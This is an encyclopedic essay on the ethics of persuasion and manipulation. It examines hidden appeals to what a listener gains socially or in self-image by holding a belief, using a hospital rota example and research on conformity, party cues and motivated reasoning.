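# Persuasion and manipulation: hidden appeals to what a listener stands to gain or lose by believing something

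## What a stake in a belief is, and how a persuader can use one without saying so

Persuasion is the attempt to change someone's mind by communicating with them while leaving them free to refuse. Much of it works by evidence and argument, but people also gain and lose things by what they believe. A friendship may rest on agreement about politics, and someone who voices a doubt at work may lose their good name there. A persuader can appeal to such a stake without mentioning it. Some of these appeals look like ordinary tact and others look like manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what separates the two.

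### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's state of mind by communicating with them, when they have some freedom in the matter. In ordinary speech, failed attempts also count as persuasion, and they raise much the same ethical questions. Because persuasion must be intentional, a person whose chance remark changes a friend's mind hasn't persuaded them. The persuader also wants the listener's view to move in a particular direction.

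Rational persuasion is narrower. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, give four conditions, which McKenna takes over. A speaker rationally persuades a listener to adopt an attitude, such as a belief, if:

1. the speaker brings the listener to adopt it;
2. the speaker does so only by giving the listener reasons for it;
3. the listener adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons;
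4. the speaker intends all of this.

The third condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose a caller urges someone to replace an old phone because it is insecure. The listener does not care about security, but while straining to hear, she notices how bad her phone sounds and decides to buy a new one. She does what the caller urged, but not because of the reasons the caller gave.

The second condition bears directly on gains and losses, because Mitchell and Douglas exclude threats and bribes from the giving of reasons. A bribe does give a person a reason of some sort, since people use "reason for belief" to mean either an evidential reason or a practical one. An evidential reason bears on whether the belief is true, as a blood test bears on whether one is ill. A practical reason is a benefit of holding the belief that has no bearing on its truth, such as the peace of mind that comes from believing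 that one is well. Someone who bribes or threatens creates a practical reason, and Mitchell and Douglas do not count that as rational persuasion. Their exclusion does not settle how to judge a speaker who only points out a practical reason that already existed.

They present the four conditions as jointly sufficient for rational persuasion, but don't claim they are necessary. To keep to uncontroversial cases, they also require the speaker to state the reasons explicitly. McKenna thinks people can give reasons without stating them, and offers the example of a film about factory farming with almost no narration. It gives viewers reasons to think the practice is wrong, though nobody in it says so. The example is convincing, and it means that leaving something unsaid does not by itself rule out rational persuasion.

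Coercion, which is easier to recognise, means getting someone to comply by force or by a threat too serious for them reasonably to resist. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, contrasts a robber who makes Valerie choose between her money and her life with a charity worker who explains why she ought to help people in need. Both want her money, but the robber coerces her, the charity worker tries to persuade her rationally, and neither manipulates her.

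Bioethicists have often used the word "manipulation" for everything that lies between rational persuasion and coercion. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* rightly criticises this usage as too crude. In Todd's example, a man who wears cologne on a date is trying to influence someone by a route other than reasons, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. A better provisional definition is that manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. This definition doesn't explain what is objectionable about manipulation, which the main theories try to do by pointing to hiddenness, bad reasons or pressure.

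The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of whether an influence is manipulative (the identification question) from the question of whether it is wrong (the evaluation question). In its example, Irving wants to change Tonya's plans. He might convince her that her friends will scorn her, or make her feel bad about herself and present his plan as the cure. Most people would call these tactics manipulative. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving is the interrogator trying to find it, the same tactics still look manipulative, but few people would say he should not use them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is presumptively wrong, so a strong enough consideration can outweigh or cancel the objection. Shlomo Cohen denies that it is even typically bad, because so much of it smooths ordinary social life.

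A persuader who gives only reasons can still treat a listener badly. Mitchell and Douglas describe a woman, Daphne, who knows that a shop is closed and wants Charles to believe that it is open. She tells him only true things: the shop normally opens at this hour, the sign in the window confirms it, and today is a weekday. Charles concludes that the shop is open. This meets their four conditions for rational persuasion, but it is still wrong.

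### What a person can have riding on a belief

A person has a stake in a belief when they gain or lose something by holding it, whether or not it is true. This differs from having a stake in the fact. A homeowner has a stake in whether the roof is sound, because a bad roof will cost money whatever the owner believes. The owner also has a stake in *believing* the roof is sound, because the belief lets them sleep and spares them from admitting they paid too much.

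Perhaps the most familiar stake in a belief is belonging to a group. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, an interview with the philosopher Daniel Williams, describes a group whose members all believe something that outsiders do not. Anyone who wants to belong has an interest in believing it too, since members are more likely to accept a fellow believer, and membership brings prestige, protection and material rewards. The interview also raises the difficulty that nobody can see a belief. A group can reward only what people say and do, so a person might in principle get the same rewards by pretending to believe.

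People can also have a stake in a belief because they want the esteem of others, even if they don't want to join a group. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (Cardiff University, 2022), Williams compares beliefs to maps that other people inspect and judge. People benefit when others accept a flattering account of their talents and motives, and they tend to believe that account themselves.

Self-image concerns what a person can think of herself in private. Someone who takes pride in being careful has something to lose by concluding that she was careless. In the same essay, Williams argues that the long tradition of explaining self-deception by the protection of the ego is largely mistaken, and that social incentives explain more. Psychologists have evidence that bears on this dispute about causes. However it is resolved, appealing to how a person sees herself is different from appealing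 to how others see her.

Finally, a belief can earn its holder money. A salesman on commission does better if he sincerely believes in the product, because sincerity helps him sell. *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) describes how people compete to supply justifications for beliefs that others already want to hold, in return for money and social rewards. This trade exists because people can bring themselves to believe what they want only if they can find some rationalisation for it. In any kind of persuasion, then, a listener with a strong stake in a belief still needs something that looks like a reason, and a persuader can supply one while relying mainly on the stake to convince them.

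### Dana and Paul

A single example makes it easier to compare the theories. Dana, a nurse, is deciding whether a new shift rota is as safe for patients as the old one. Her colleague Paul designed the new rota and wants her to think it is. Here are five ways their conversation might go.

1. Paul shows Dana the error counts under the old rota and the new one.
2. Paul tells Dana that the team will be hurt if she doubts the rota. He adds that this does not show that the rota is safe.
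3. Paul says that the nurses people look up to have all come round to the rota. He intends Dana's wish to be one of them to move her, and he would deny this if she asked.
4. Paul says the same words as in version 3, but as plain news. The effect on Dana's wish to be one of those nurses has not crossed his mind.
5. Paul sees that loyalty is keeping Dana from looking at the error counts. He has a friend whom she trusts present them to her.

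In version 1 Paul offers evidence. In version 2 he offers a practical reason and openly says that it is one. This is unusual, but it helps us find out whether the problem with such appeals is using a stake or hiding it. Version 3 is a concealed appeal, because Paul tries to persuade Dana with a stake without presenting it as a reason to be persuaded. In version 5 he gives her the same figures as in version 1, but he also appeals to one of her attachments to get her to look at evidence she was avoiding because of another.

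### Ways of leaving the appeal unsaid

Paul's remark in version 3 is an insinuation. He says that certain nurses have changed their minds and lets Dana infer that agreeing would put her in their company. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* studies this kind of speech, in which an innocuous sentence carries a second message "off record". According to *Sounds of Silence* (2017), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, people resort to it when they are unsure how a risky message will be received or want to limit their responsibility for it later. If Dana objects, Paul can say that he was only passing on news. But Camp points out that others can still hold the speaker to the hidden message when no reasonable reading of the words leaves it out.

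A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Mary stopped smoking", an example from *Stupefying* (Deigan 2022), takes for granted that Mary once smoked. A listener who never knew this will usually accept it without comment. The same thing happens with a question. Someone asked "Has Mary stopped smoking?" may answer that they have no idea and still come away accepting that she smoked. Paul could exploit this by asking Dana whether she is still siding with the complainers. If she says no, she hasn't challenged the idea that the doubters are complainers and that she was one of them. Her standing is now at stake, though the question openly raised only her present opinion.

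A persuader's choice of words can also appeal to a stake without the listener being aware of a second message. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, gives the example of American politicians who call for a crackdown on "inner city" crime. "Inner city" has come to suggest Black people, and it can stir racial attitudes in voters who would reject an openly racist appeal. The stake for those voters is their self-image, since they want to think of themselves as people who believe in equality.

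The best evidence that Saul cites for this mechanism comes from the 1988 presidential campaign. An advertisement for George H. W. Bush attacked his opponent over a crime by Willie Horton, a Black prisoner on temporary release. It showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that the more people saw of the advertisement, the more strongly racial resentment predicted support for Bush, and that this link began to weaken once Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. This is stronger evidence than the change in the polls during the same weeks, which had many possible causes. It suggests that some appeals work only while nobody spells them out. It is uncertain how general this is. Saul had expected a more explicit racial appeal to fail with such voters, but was no longer convinced after Donald Trump's rise.

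Choosing a messenger need not involve any special wording. McKenna mentions campaigns that ask religious leaders to make the case for acting on climate change because the audience shares their values. A religious leader may use exactly the words a scientist would. Paul's choice in version 5 is similar, because Dana can infer from the friend's presence that people on her side take the figures seriously, without anyone saying so.

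### The same words, with and without the intention

Versions 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart because the words, the speaker and the listener are the same. The effect may be the same too, with Dana coming to think the rota is safe because she wants to be one of the nurses people look up to. The only difference is that in version 3 Paul is counting on her wish and has a denial ready, while in version 4 he is doing neither.

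Mitchell and Douglas distinguish a persuasive act from an act that merely has the effect of persuading. Version 4 is not persuasion under that distinction. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* likewise separates persuading from informing by the communicator's intentions and by whether there is a push in some direction. Saul allows that a dogwhistle, a coded phrase like "inner city", may be intentional or unintentional. This is good precedent for calling the two versions different acts, but it does not show that Dana has less to complain about in version 4.

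If an influence is manipulative because of what happens in the listener, then either both of Paul's remarks, the innocent one and the calculated one, are manipulation or neither is. If the speaker's purpose is what matters, only the calculated remark, version 3, can be manipulation, and Dana could not tell from a recording of the conversation whether Paul had manipulated her.

The remark is also, to some extent, evidence. Experienced nurses know a good deal about what makes a ward dangerous, so if they have changed their minds about the rota, that is some reason to think it safe. McKenna, drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, makes a similar point about employers who automatically enrol their staff in a pension scheme. The enrolment is an unspoken recommendation, and staff with grounds to trust the employer are sensible to follow it. In either version, Dana could treat Paul's news the same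 way and give her own standing no weight. The pair is difficult because she could equally be moved by the wish to belong, and may not be able to tell which of the two moved her.

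## How social rewards and self-image change what people believe

Dana can't decide to believe that the rota is safe just because she would like to be a nurse people look up to. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines an offer of a billion dollars to anyone who sincerely comes to believe that the earth is flat, with a machine to check whether they really believe it. Most people would fail to earn the money, however much they wanted it.

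If wanting to believe something is not enough, a stake has to affect belief by changing how a person handles evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whom Joshi quotes, reviewed the research on this "motivated reasoning" in 1990. Like Williams, she thought people need a justification for what they want to believe, and added that they typically don't realise their goals have biased their search for one.

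### How a stake gets into someone's reasoning

Having a stake in a belief can affect which evidence a person looks for. Dana could ask for the error counts, or she could ask a few of Paul's supporters how the new shifts are going. If she would rather not find a problem, she will be drawn to asking the supporters, and this will feel like ordinary diligence. Joshi thinks it plausible that political partisans actively avoid some kinds of knowledge.

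It can also affect how hard she tests the evidence she does see. If the counts turn out badly for the rota, Dana may ask whether staff have started recording more minor errors, or whether one bad week distorted the total. These are sensible questions, but she is biased if she doesn't also ask them when the figures favour the rota. According to research that Joshi cites, people are better at spotting the mistakes in a political argument when they already reject its conclusion.

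Finally, a stake can affect when she stops looking for arguments. Joshi's *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents* describes a theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who compare reason to a lawyer. In their account, people use reason to justify their views to others and tend to stop once they have enough support for their own side. Mercier and Sperber think this can work well in a group, because opponents will look for the arguments on the other side. It works less well on a ward where everyone has the same reason to think well of the rota, because nobody is looking for arguments against it.

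Paul's remark about the nurses people look up to can influence Dana at any of these points. Before she opens the error counts, it gives her more to lose by finding a bad result. Once she has seen a bad result, it gives her a motive to look for flaws in it. If she has just heard something good about the rota, it encourages her to stop looking.

### What this does to Dana's confidence

Suppose Dana starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the rota is safe, which means odds of 1 to 1. She then sees a report of medication errors that is four times likelier if the rota is unsafe than if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of those likelihoods:

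1/1 × 1/4 = 1/4

Odds of 1 to 4 mean that her confidence that the rota is safe should fall to 20%. If her stake leads her to treat the report as only twice as likely on an unsafe rota as on a safe one, she multiplies her odds by 1/2 instead, and her confidence falls only to about 33%. The bias is hard for her to notice because she has still moved in the right direction. She would need a second report just as bad, discounted in the same way, to reach the 20% that the first one warranted.

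She can also go wrong by stopping too early, even if she correctly weighs all the evidence she has seen. Suppose a colleague first tells her something that is twice as likely if the rota is safe than if it isn't. Her odds that it is safe become 2 to 1, or about 67%, and they stay there if she looks no further. Reading the error report and weighing it properly would have brought them down to 2 to 4, or about 33%.

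Paul's hint complicates the calculation, because the opinion of experienced nurses is evidence too. Suppose they are twice as likely to come to support a safe rota as an unsafe one. If Dana has no stake, gives the error report its full weight and then takes the nurses' opinion into account, her odds that the rota is safe are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a probability of about 33%. She would reach the same figure if she ignored their judgement and played down the error report to fit in with them. If she both counts their opinion and plays down the report, she is back at 50%, where she started. So we can't tell from Dana's final opinion alone whether Paul's remark informed her or appealed to her wish to belong.

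### Socially adaptive belief

In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams argues that people sometimes form beliefs because of how they unconsciously expect others to react. He says others often reward people for holding ungrounded beliefs and punish them for holding reasonable ones.

People could still try to get the rewards by pretending to believe, but Joshi, drawing on the philosopher Eric Funkhouser, points out that pretending has drawbacks. People are fairly good at detecting insincerity, and keeping track of who is listening and which story they have heard is tiring. Pretending is also uncomfortable for anyone who wants to think of herself as honest. In Dana's case, social reward and self-image work together. Her colleagues give her a reason to say that the rota is safe, and because she wants to be honest, she also has a reason to believe it.

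These pressures shouldn't affect all beliefs equally. Joshi expects people to form socially adaptive beliefs when being wrong does them almost no harm, other people care a great deal what they believe, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. A single voter's opinion about climate policy fits, since her vote will almost never decide anything. Dana's case fits less well. Her colleagues care what she thinks, but she will be working the shifts herself, and someone has counted the errors, though patients would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. If Joshi is right, Paul's hint should influence Dana less than a party influences its voters, and it should influence her less once she has seen the counts.

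Not everyone thinks social reward is the main cause of badly founded beliefs. Mueller, in *Bad Social Norms rather than Bad Believers*, argues that many people who hold them are following their community's norms about whom to trust and how much evidence to ask for. If the nurses on Dana's ward have always trusted senior colleagues over spreadsheets, she might discount the error counts without caring about her own standing. Making it safe for Dana to disagree would help if she feared losing friends, but would do little if she sincerely thought spreadsheets were a poor guide to safety.

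### Other people's views as evidence and as pressure

Paul's remark could move Dana in two ways, which Deutsch and Gerard named in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting information from another person as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to another person's positive expectations. These are expectations that make people feel good when they meet them and alienated when they don't. Deutsch and Gerard allow that the expectations may be a person's own, so their definition covers self-image as well as approval.

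They developed the distinction to explain Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated each male student in a group whose other members were secretly working with the experimenter. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested this way made errors in the majority's direction on 36.8% of those trials, whereas students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the 123 never gave in, and slightly more than a quarter gave in at least eight times out of 12.

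Asch then had 14 students write their answers down while the majority went on answering aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%, so much of the conformity in the main experiment probably came from reluctance to contradict people to their faces. All but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's, so pressure may have caused some of the remaining errors too. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 14 students.

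Deutsch and Gerard tried to get closer to real privacy, using 101 students at New York University across several versions of the task. In one version, students sat face to face with three confederates. In another, they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, believing that lights on a panel showed the answers of three other students. Out of a possible 24 errors, students averaged 7.1 face to face and 5.9 behind partitions, with 13 students in each version. The difference may have been small because many students behind partitions didn't realise that nobody could identify their answers. Deutsch and Gerard think informational influence explains much of the remaining error, since it is reasonable to give some weight to what three other people report seeing.

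Their most striking result came when they offered a prize for accuracy. They told 15 students behind partitions that, out of twenty groups, the five with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Average errors rose to 12.5, even though every mistake now hurt the group. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without being asked about it, that they had felt an obligation to the others, and none of the comparison students did. Being on a team can evidently make people less accurate even when the whole team would gain from accuracy.

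The same experiment bears on the dispute about whether people are protecting their self-image or their reputation. Some students behind the partitions first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad, which they knew nobody else would see, and wiped it after each trial. They made 3.9 errors on average, against 5.9 for students who wrote nothing. Students who wrote in ink on unsigned sheets made only 1.4, and Deutsch and Gerard suspected that they felt others might see the paper. Staying true to their own judgement in private seems to have had some effect on the students, and a possible audience seems to have had a larger one. This gives modest support to Williams's view that social incentives matter more than the ego, though the pad may also have helped by reminding students of their first answer. Self-image still matters to some extent. *Belief*, a paper on how people form and revise beliefs,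 notes that they sometimes resist good evidence against beliefs central to how they see themselves, which is one reason psychologists have tried affirming people's other qualities before presenting such evidence.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated Asch's basic finding with 210 people at the University of Bern. The error rate was 33%, and 25% among subjects paid for correct answers. When the confederates gave opinions on political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, subjects conformed 38% of the time.

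Earlier studies of how payment affects conformity had conflicting results. In one by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, the chance of winning $20 halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. This makes sense if people who can't work out the answer treat the majority as their best evidence.

### Party cues

In politics, the nearest thing to Paul's hint is a party cue, a signal of which party supports a policy. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen reported four experiments on such cues. In the first, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students read what looked like a newspaper report about a welfare proposal. Some read about a programme more generous than any in existence, which paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child. Others read about an unusually harsh one that paid $250. The report also said either that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives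 and 10% of Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 on average when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Liberals did not significantly prefer the generous plan, and conservatives did not significantly prefer the harsh one.

The students could tell the plans apart. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan (4.75) to the harsh one (3.31). Those who heard the parties' positions preferred a harsh plan with Democratic support (5.00) to a generous one with Republican support (3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare were no less affected. The same reversal appeared in a third experiment, with 31 conservatives. They reported reading just as closely,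 and remembered as many details, when they knew the parties' positions as when they didn't.

Cohen's last experiment shows most clearly how the cue worked. He gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme and asked them to write an editorial about it, which they thought would go to a policy institute. When the report did not mention the parties, 76% wrote in favour. When it said that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against. Students who knew of the Democrats' opposition also tended to picture menial work and low pay, while the others tended to picture useful training and good wages. Dana might do something similar with a phrase like "minor incidents" in an error report.

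Cohen also asked students what had shaped their opinions. In the first experiment, they rated their own philosophy of government highest (5.88 out of 7), followed by the details of the proposal (5.71). They rated the views of the typical Democrat or Republican lowest (3.25). In the job-training experiment, they more readily saw party influence in other people than in themselves, especially in their opponents.

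The students in Cohen's experiments probably noticed some of their group's influence and badly underestimated it, so Cohen's conclusion that people are blind to it is a little too strong. In the second experiment, students who knew where the parties stood rated the parties' influence at 3.46, and students who had heard nothing about the parties rated it at 2.91. The third experiment and a small follow-up study found gaps of almost exactly the same size. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, but the samples were small and the differences were all in the same direction.

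Following the party was not obviously irrational, either. A party usually shares its supporters' values, so its endorsement is some evidence that they would approve of a policy if they thought it through. It is harder to defend students who gave almost no weight to the policy details in front of them.

Newer research suggests that policy details can matter more than this. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large experiments with American adults by Ryan McKay and a colleague. Giving people clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. The cues still had an effect, which varied by issue. Outside the laboratory, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* that Finnish voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare reforms that their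 own parties had begun.

### Identity-protective reasoning and its replications

The social scientist Dan Kahan has argued that people weigh evidence in ways that protect their place in a group. In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us*, Williams describes this identity-protective reasoning as putting attachment to a group ahead of accurate beliefs. This could be why Dana plays down the error report.

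Kahan and three colleagues published the best-known evidence for a strong form of the idea in 2017, using a puzzle about gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in about 75% of them and in about 84% of the others. But gun control looks harmful at a glance, because 223 is larger than 107.

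*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) describes an experiment by Kahan's team. Some participants saw a table about gun control and others saw one about a skin cream, and the researchers randomly varied which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the gun control table they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate people were therefore the most divided, an effect known as motivated numeracy.

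This result became famous but has not replicated well. Stagnaro and colleagues cite one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. In one of the failures, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used a modified version of the study to test 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. Another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who interpreted figures on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

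Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that the failures might come from small samples that did not represent the American public. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's blog, also disputed whether one early failure was a convincing replication. To address the complaint about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, twice as many as in the original study. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Across five political topics, people who were good with numbers were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics.

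People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to interpret the table correctly when the answer suited their political side. So there is good evidence that identity affects how people read data, but little reason to think that skill with numbers makes the problem worse.

Even the simpler effect might not come from a wish to protect an identity. People on opposite sides start with different beliefs, and someone confident that gun control works has some reason to suspect she has misread a table that suggests otherwise. Different starting beliefs can also produce large disagreements without any bias. A nurse who began 90% sure of the rota would still be 69% sure after weighing the same error report correctly, while Dana would be at 20%.

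Stagnaro and colleagues checked this explanation by controlling for what people already believed about the topic. The effect of identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is decent evidence that prior belief doesn't explain the whole effect, although surveys measure prior beliefs only roughly.

### What people believe and what they say

All these experiments record what people say, write or press, so researchers have to infer what those people believe. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that people use two concepts of belief in everyday life. They use one to track what a person takes to be true, and the other has more to do with the person's social identity. A voter who tells a pollster that the other party has ruined the economy may mainly be saying which party she supports.

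One way to separate what people believe from what they say is to let them answer in private. In Cohen's follow-up study, 29 liberals gave their opinions anonymously, in sealed envelopes. Their average support for a generous welfare plan was still lower if they had read that Democrats opposed it (4.07, against 5.20 otherwise), so they can't have been answering this way only to impress the experimenter.

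Paying people for correct answers can help show whether they believe what they say. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans on a factual question shrinks when a correct answer earns money, part of the gap was probably loyalty rather than belief. Payment had a similar effect in Franzen and Mader's experiment, where it removed about a quarter of the errors people made in judging lines. That fraction can't safely be applied to politics, where the facts are harder to check and many disputes are not about facts. Payment is also an imperfect test, because people may think harder for money or give whatever answer they expect the experimenter to count as correct.

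What people do despite a risk to themselves is often better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* (2022) points out that scepticism about Covid can win someone approval among fellow sceptics and also lead them to refuse a vaccine. Refusing it suggests more about what they believe than repeating a slogan would.

Dana might agree with Paul at a staff meeting and still double-check every drug chart on the new shifts. Then he has changed what she says but hasn't persuaded her in O'Keefe's sense, because her state of mind hasn't changed. If she stops double-checking, his hint has changed what she believes, and her patients could be harmed if she is wrong.

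## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

If Paul's hint stops Dana double-checking the drug charts, she probably won't know that it did. If someone asks why she trusts the rota, she will mention the experienced nurses who support it, or say that the error report looked less alarming on a second reading. On one view, Paul's hint counts as manipulation because it influences Dana in a way she can't see.

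The best-known version is in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The weaknesses include fears, desires and mental shortcuts. In one example, which is very close to Paul's hint, a manipulator can let people know that others have decided a certain way to trigger their tendency to conform.

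### The case for the view

Other people influence us all the time, but mostly we don't feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues think this is because we can usually notice an influence, understand it and allow for it when we decide. Persuasion and coercion both leave us able to do this. A woman who hands her purse to a robber knows exactly why she is doing it, and she resents the choice he has given her. Someone who discovers she was manipulated feels played, because she realises she did not understand her own motives at the time.

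They also describe a doctor who advertises his contact details to visitors to a health website, which is harmless. But suppose the doctor is a psychiatrist who shows the advertisement only to people he suspects of being depressed, at the hours when he expects them to feel worst. Every word is still true, and the treatment may do them good. The trouble is that they don't know why they are seeing the advertisement then, so they can't take the reason into account.

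Another example that favours the view comes from one of its critics. Shlomo Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, imagines a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to think, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company has not lied to or pressured anyone. The natural complaint is that the colour affected the buyers' judgement without their noticing.

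Hiding the influence matters even more when it appeals to what the listener stands to gain or lose. If Paul told Dana to believe the rota was safe because people would then look up to her, she would see at once that this had nothing to do with patients. When he only hints at it, her wish to be looked up to can make her question the error report more closely, and she will take each doubt about the report for her own good judgement. If she knew this was happening, she could correct for it by giving the report its full weight or asking someone from another ward to read it.

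Knowing Paul's purpose would also change how much weight Dana should give his news. If he were just passing on opinions as he heard them, she would get a fairly representative sample, but because he is trying to persuade her, he has a motive to mention the nurses she admires and leave out any others who still have doubts. Since he hides this purpose, Dana may overrate his news as well as fail to correct for her own wish to belong.

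For Susser and colleagues, the basic harm of manipulation is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions. They think autonomy requires both the ability to think a choice through and motives the person would endorse on reflection. A hidden influence can damage both, even when it makes her better off. They imagine a person who has fought a bad habit all her life and one day finds it gone. She would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. On this account, manipulation therefore always does some harm, but it is not always wrong, because it might be the only way to save someone's life.

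### Earlier versions, and hidden intentions

Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, had already made the target's ignorance central. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out Ware's four conditions for saying that A manipulated B:

1. A changes B's tastes, lifestyle or values, the goods B chooses, B's reasons for choosing them, or the weight those reasons carry.
2. A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes.
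3. B does not know about, or does not understand, the ways in which A affects the choice.
4. People would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for all the results.

Withholding information is one way to structure alternatives, so Paul would meet the second condition if he kept quiet about nurses who have doubts. The third condition is usefully broad because it covers cases where Dana hears every word Paul says but doesn't understand how his words affect her.

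On Alan Strudler's 2005 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If Dana would have changed her mind even after seeing through the hint, Paul doesn't meet this condition. He might still be manipulating her, since Strudler doesn't claim that the condition covers every case. Susser and colleagues don't require that the influence work only because it is hidden.

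Other philosophers think that the manipulator's intention must be hidden. Shakespeare's Othello knows that Iago is influencing him, but believes that Iago is acting as a friend. According to Radim Bělohrad, a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. Bělohrad thinks that an attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation even if it fails, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

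Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, develops a similar idea for politics. He defines a manipulator as someone who intentionally tries to get another person to want, intend or do something other than what the manipulator thinks they already want or intend. The manipulator's methods obscure his intentions towards them and make those intentions deniable. In one of Whitfield's cases, a lobbying group makes its leaflets look like utility bills. People can see the leaflet, but they pay attention to it because they mistake its purpose.

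### What the view implies about Paul

These theories handle Version 3, the calculated hint, best. Paul is using Dana's wish to be one of the admired nurses while posing as someone with news to pass on. But the theories require that Dana could not *easily* become aware of the influence, and a minute's thought about why Paul mentioned those particular nurses might be enough to reveal it. The sensible answer seems to be Susser and colleagues' suggestion that manipulation may come in degrees, depending on how well people understand what is influencing them. Paul's hint is more manipulative if Dana would need an hour to see through it than if she would need a minute.

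In version 2, where Paul mentions the team's feelings and admits that they are not evidence, he hides neither the appeal nor his purpose, so none of these theories counts this as manipulation. But Dana can know what Paul is appealing to without knowing how much it has influenced her. The students in the party-cue experiments knew which party supported each plan, yet they seem to have underestimated how much this affected them. Dana might likewise agree with Paul's disclaimer and still judge the rota more leniently. A defender of the view has to say whether the target must be unaware of the appeal, the purpose or the effect. If being unaware of the effect is enough, even version 2 may involve a hidden influence, although Paul has not hidden it.

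In version 4, Paul says the same words as plain news. He does not intend to use Dana's wish, so he does not manipulate her. But most of what Susser and colleagues say about harm still applies to Dana, who is just as unaware of her own motives, so their account of the harm covers more cases than their definition of manipulation does. Dana is somewhat better off than in version 3, because an innocent Paul has no reason to choose his news to suit her weaknesses.

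### Open manipulation and harmless secrets

Many people think some manipulation is entirely open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike doesn't hide what he wants or how he hopes to get it. Nagging and peer pressure are often just as open.

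Shlomo Cohen gives an example involving self-image. Dan feels lazy and wants John to solve a maths problem for him, so he says that the problem is too hard for him but that John will surely work it out in no time. John knows that flattery is his weak spot and can see what Dan is doing, but the flattery works anyway.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. That could be true of Dan, but it doesn't describe Mike well, who thinks Janice ought to feel guilty and doesn't hide it.

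Bělohrad offers a different defence. He accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator and give in anyway, but thinks what matters is whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about his intentions. Dan could hardly say, "I am flattering you so that you will do my work." Shlomo Cohen answers that announcing a tactic is different from using it. A mother who says that she could make her daughter feel guilty has done nothing to cause the guilt, so it is no surprise if the announcement has no effect. John also already knows why Dan is flattering him.

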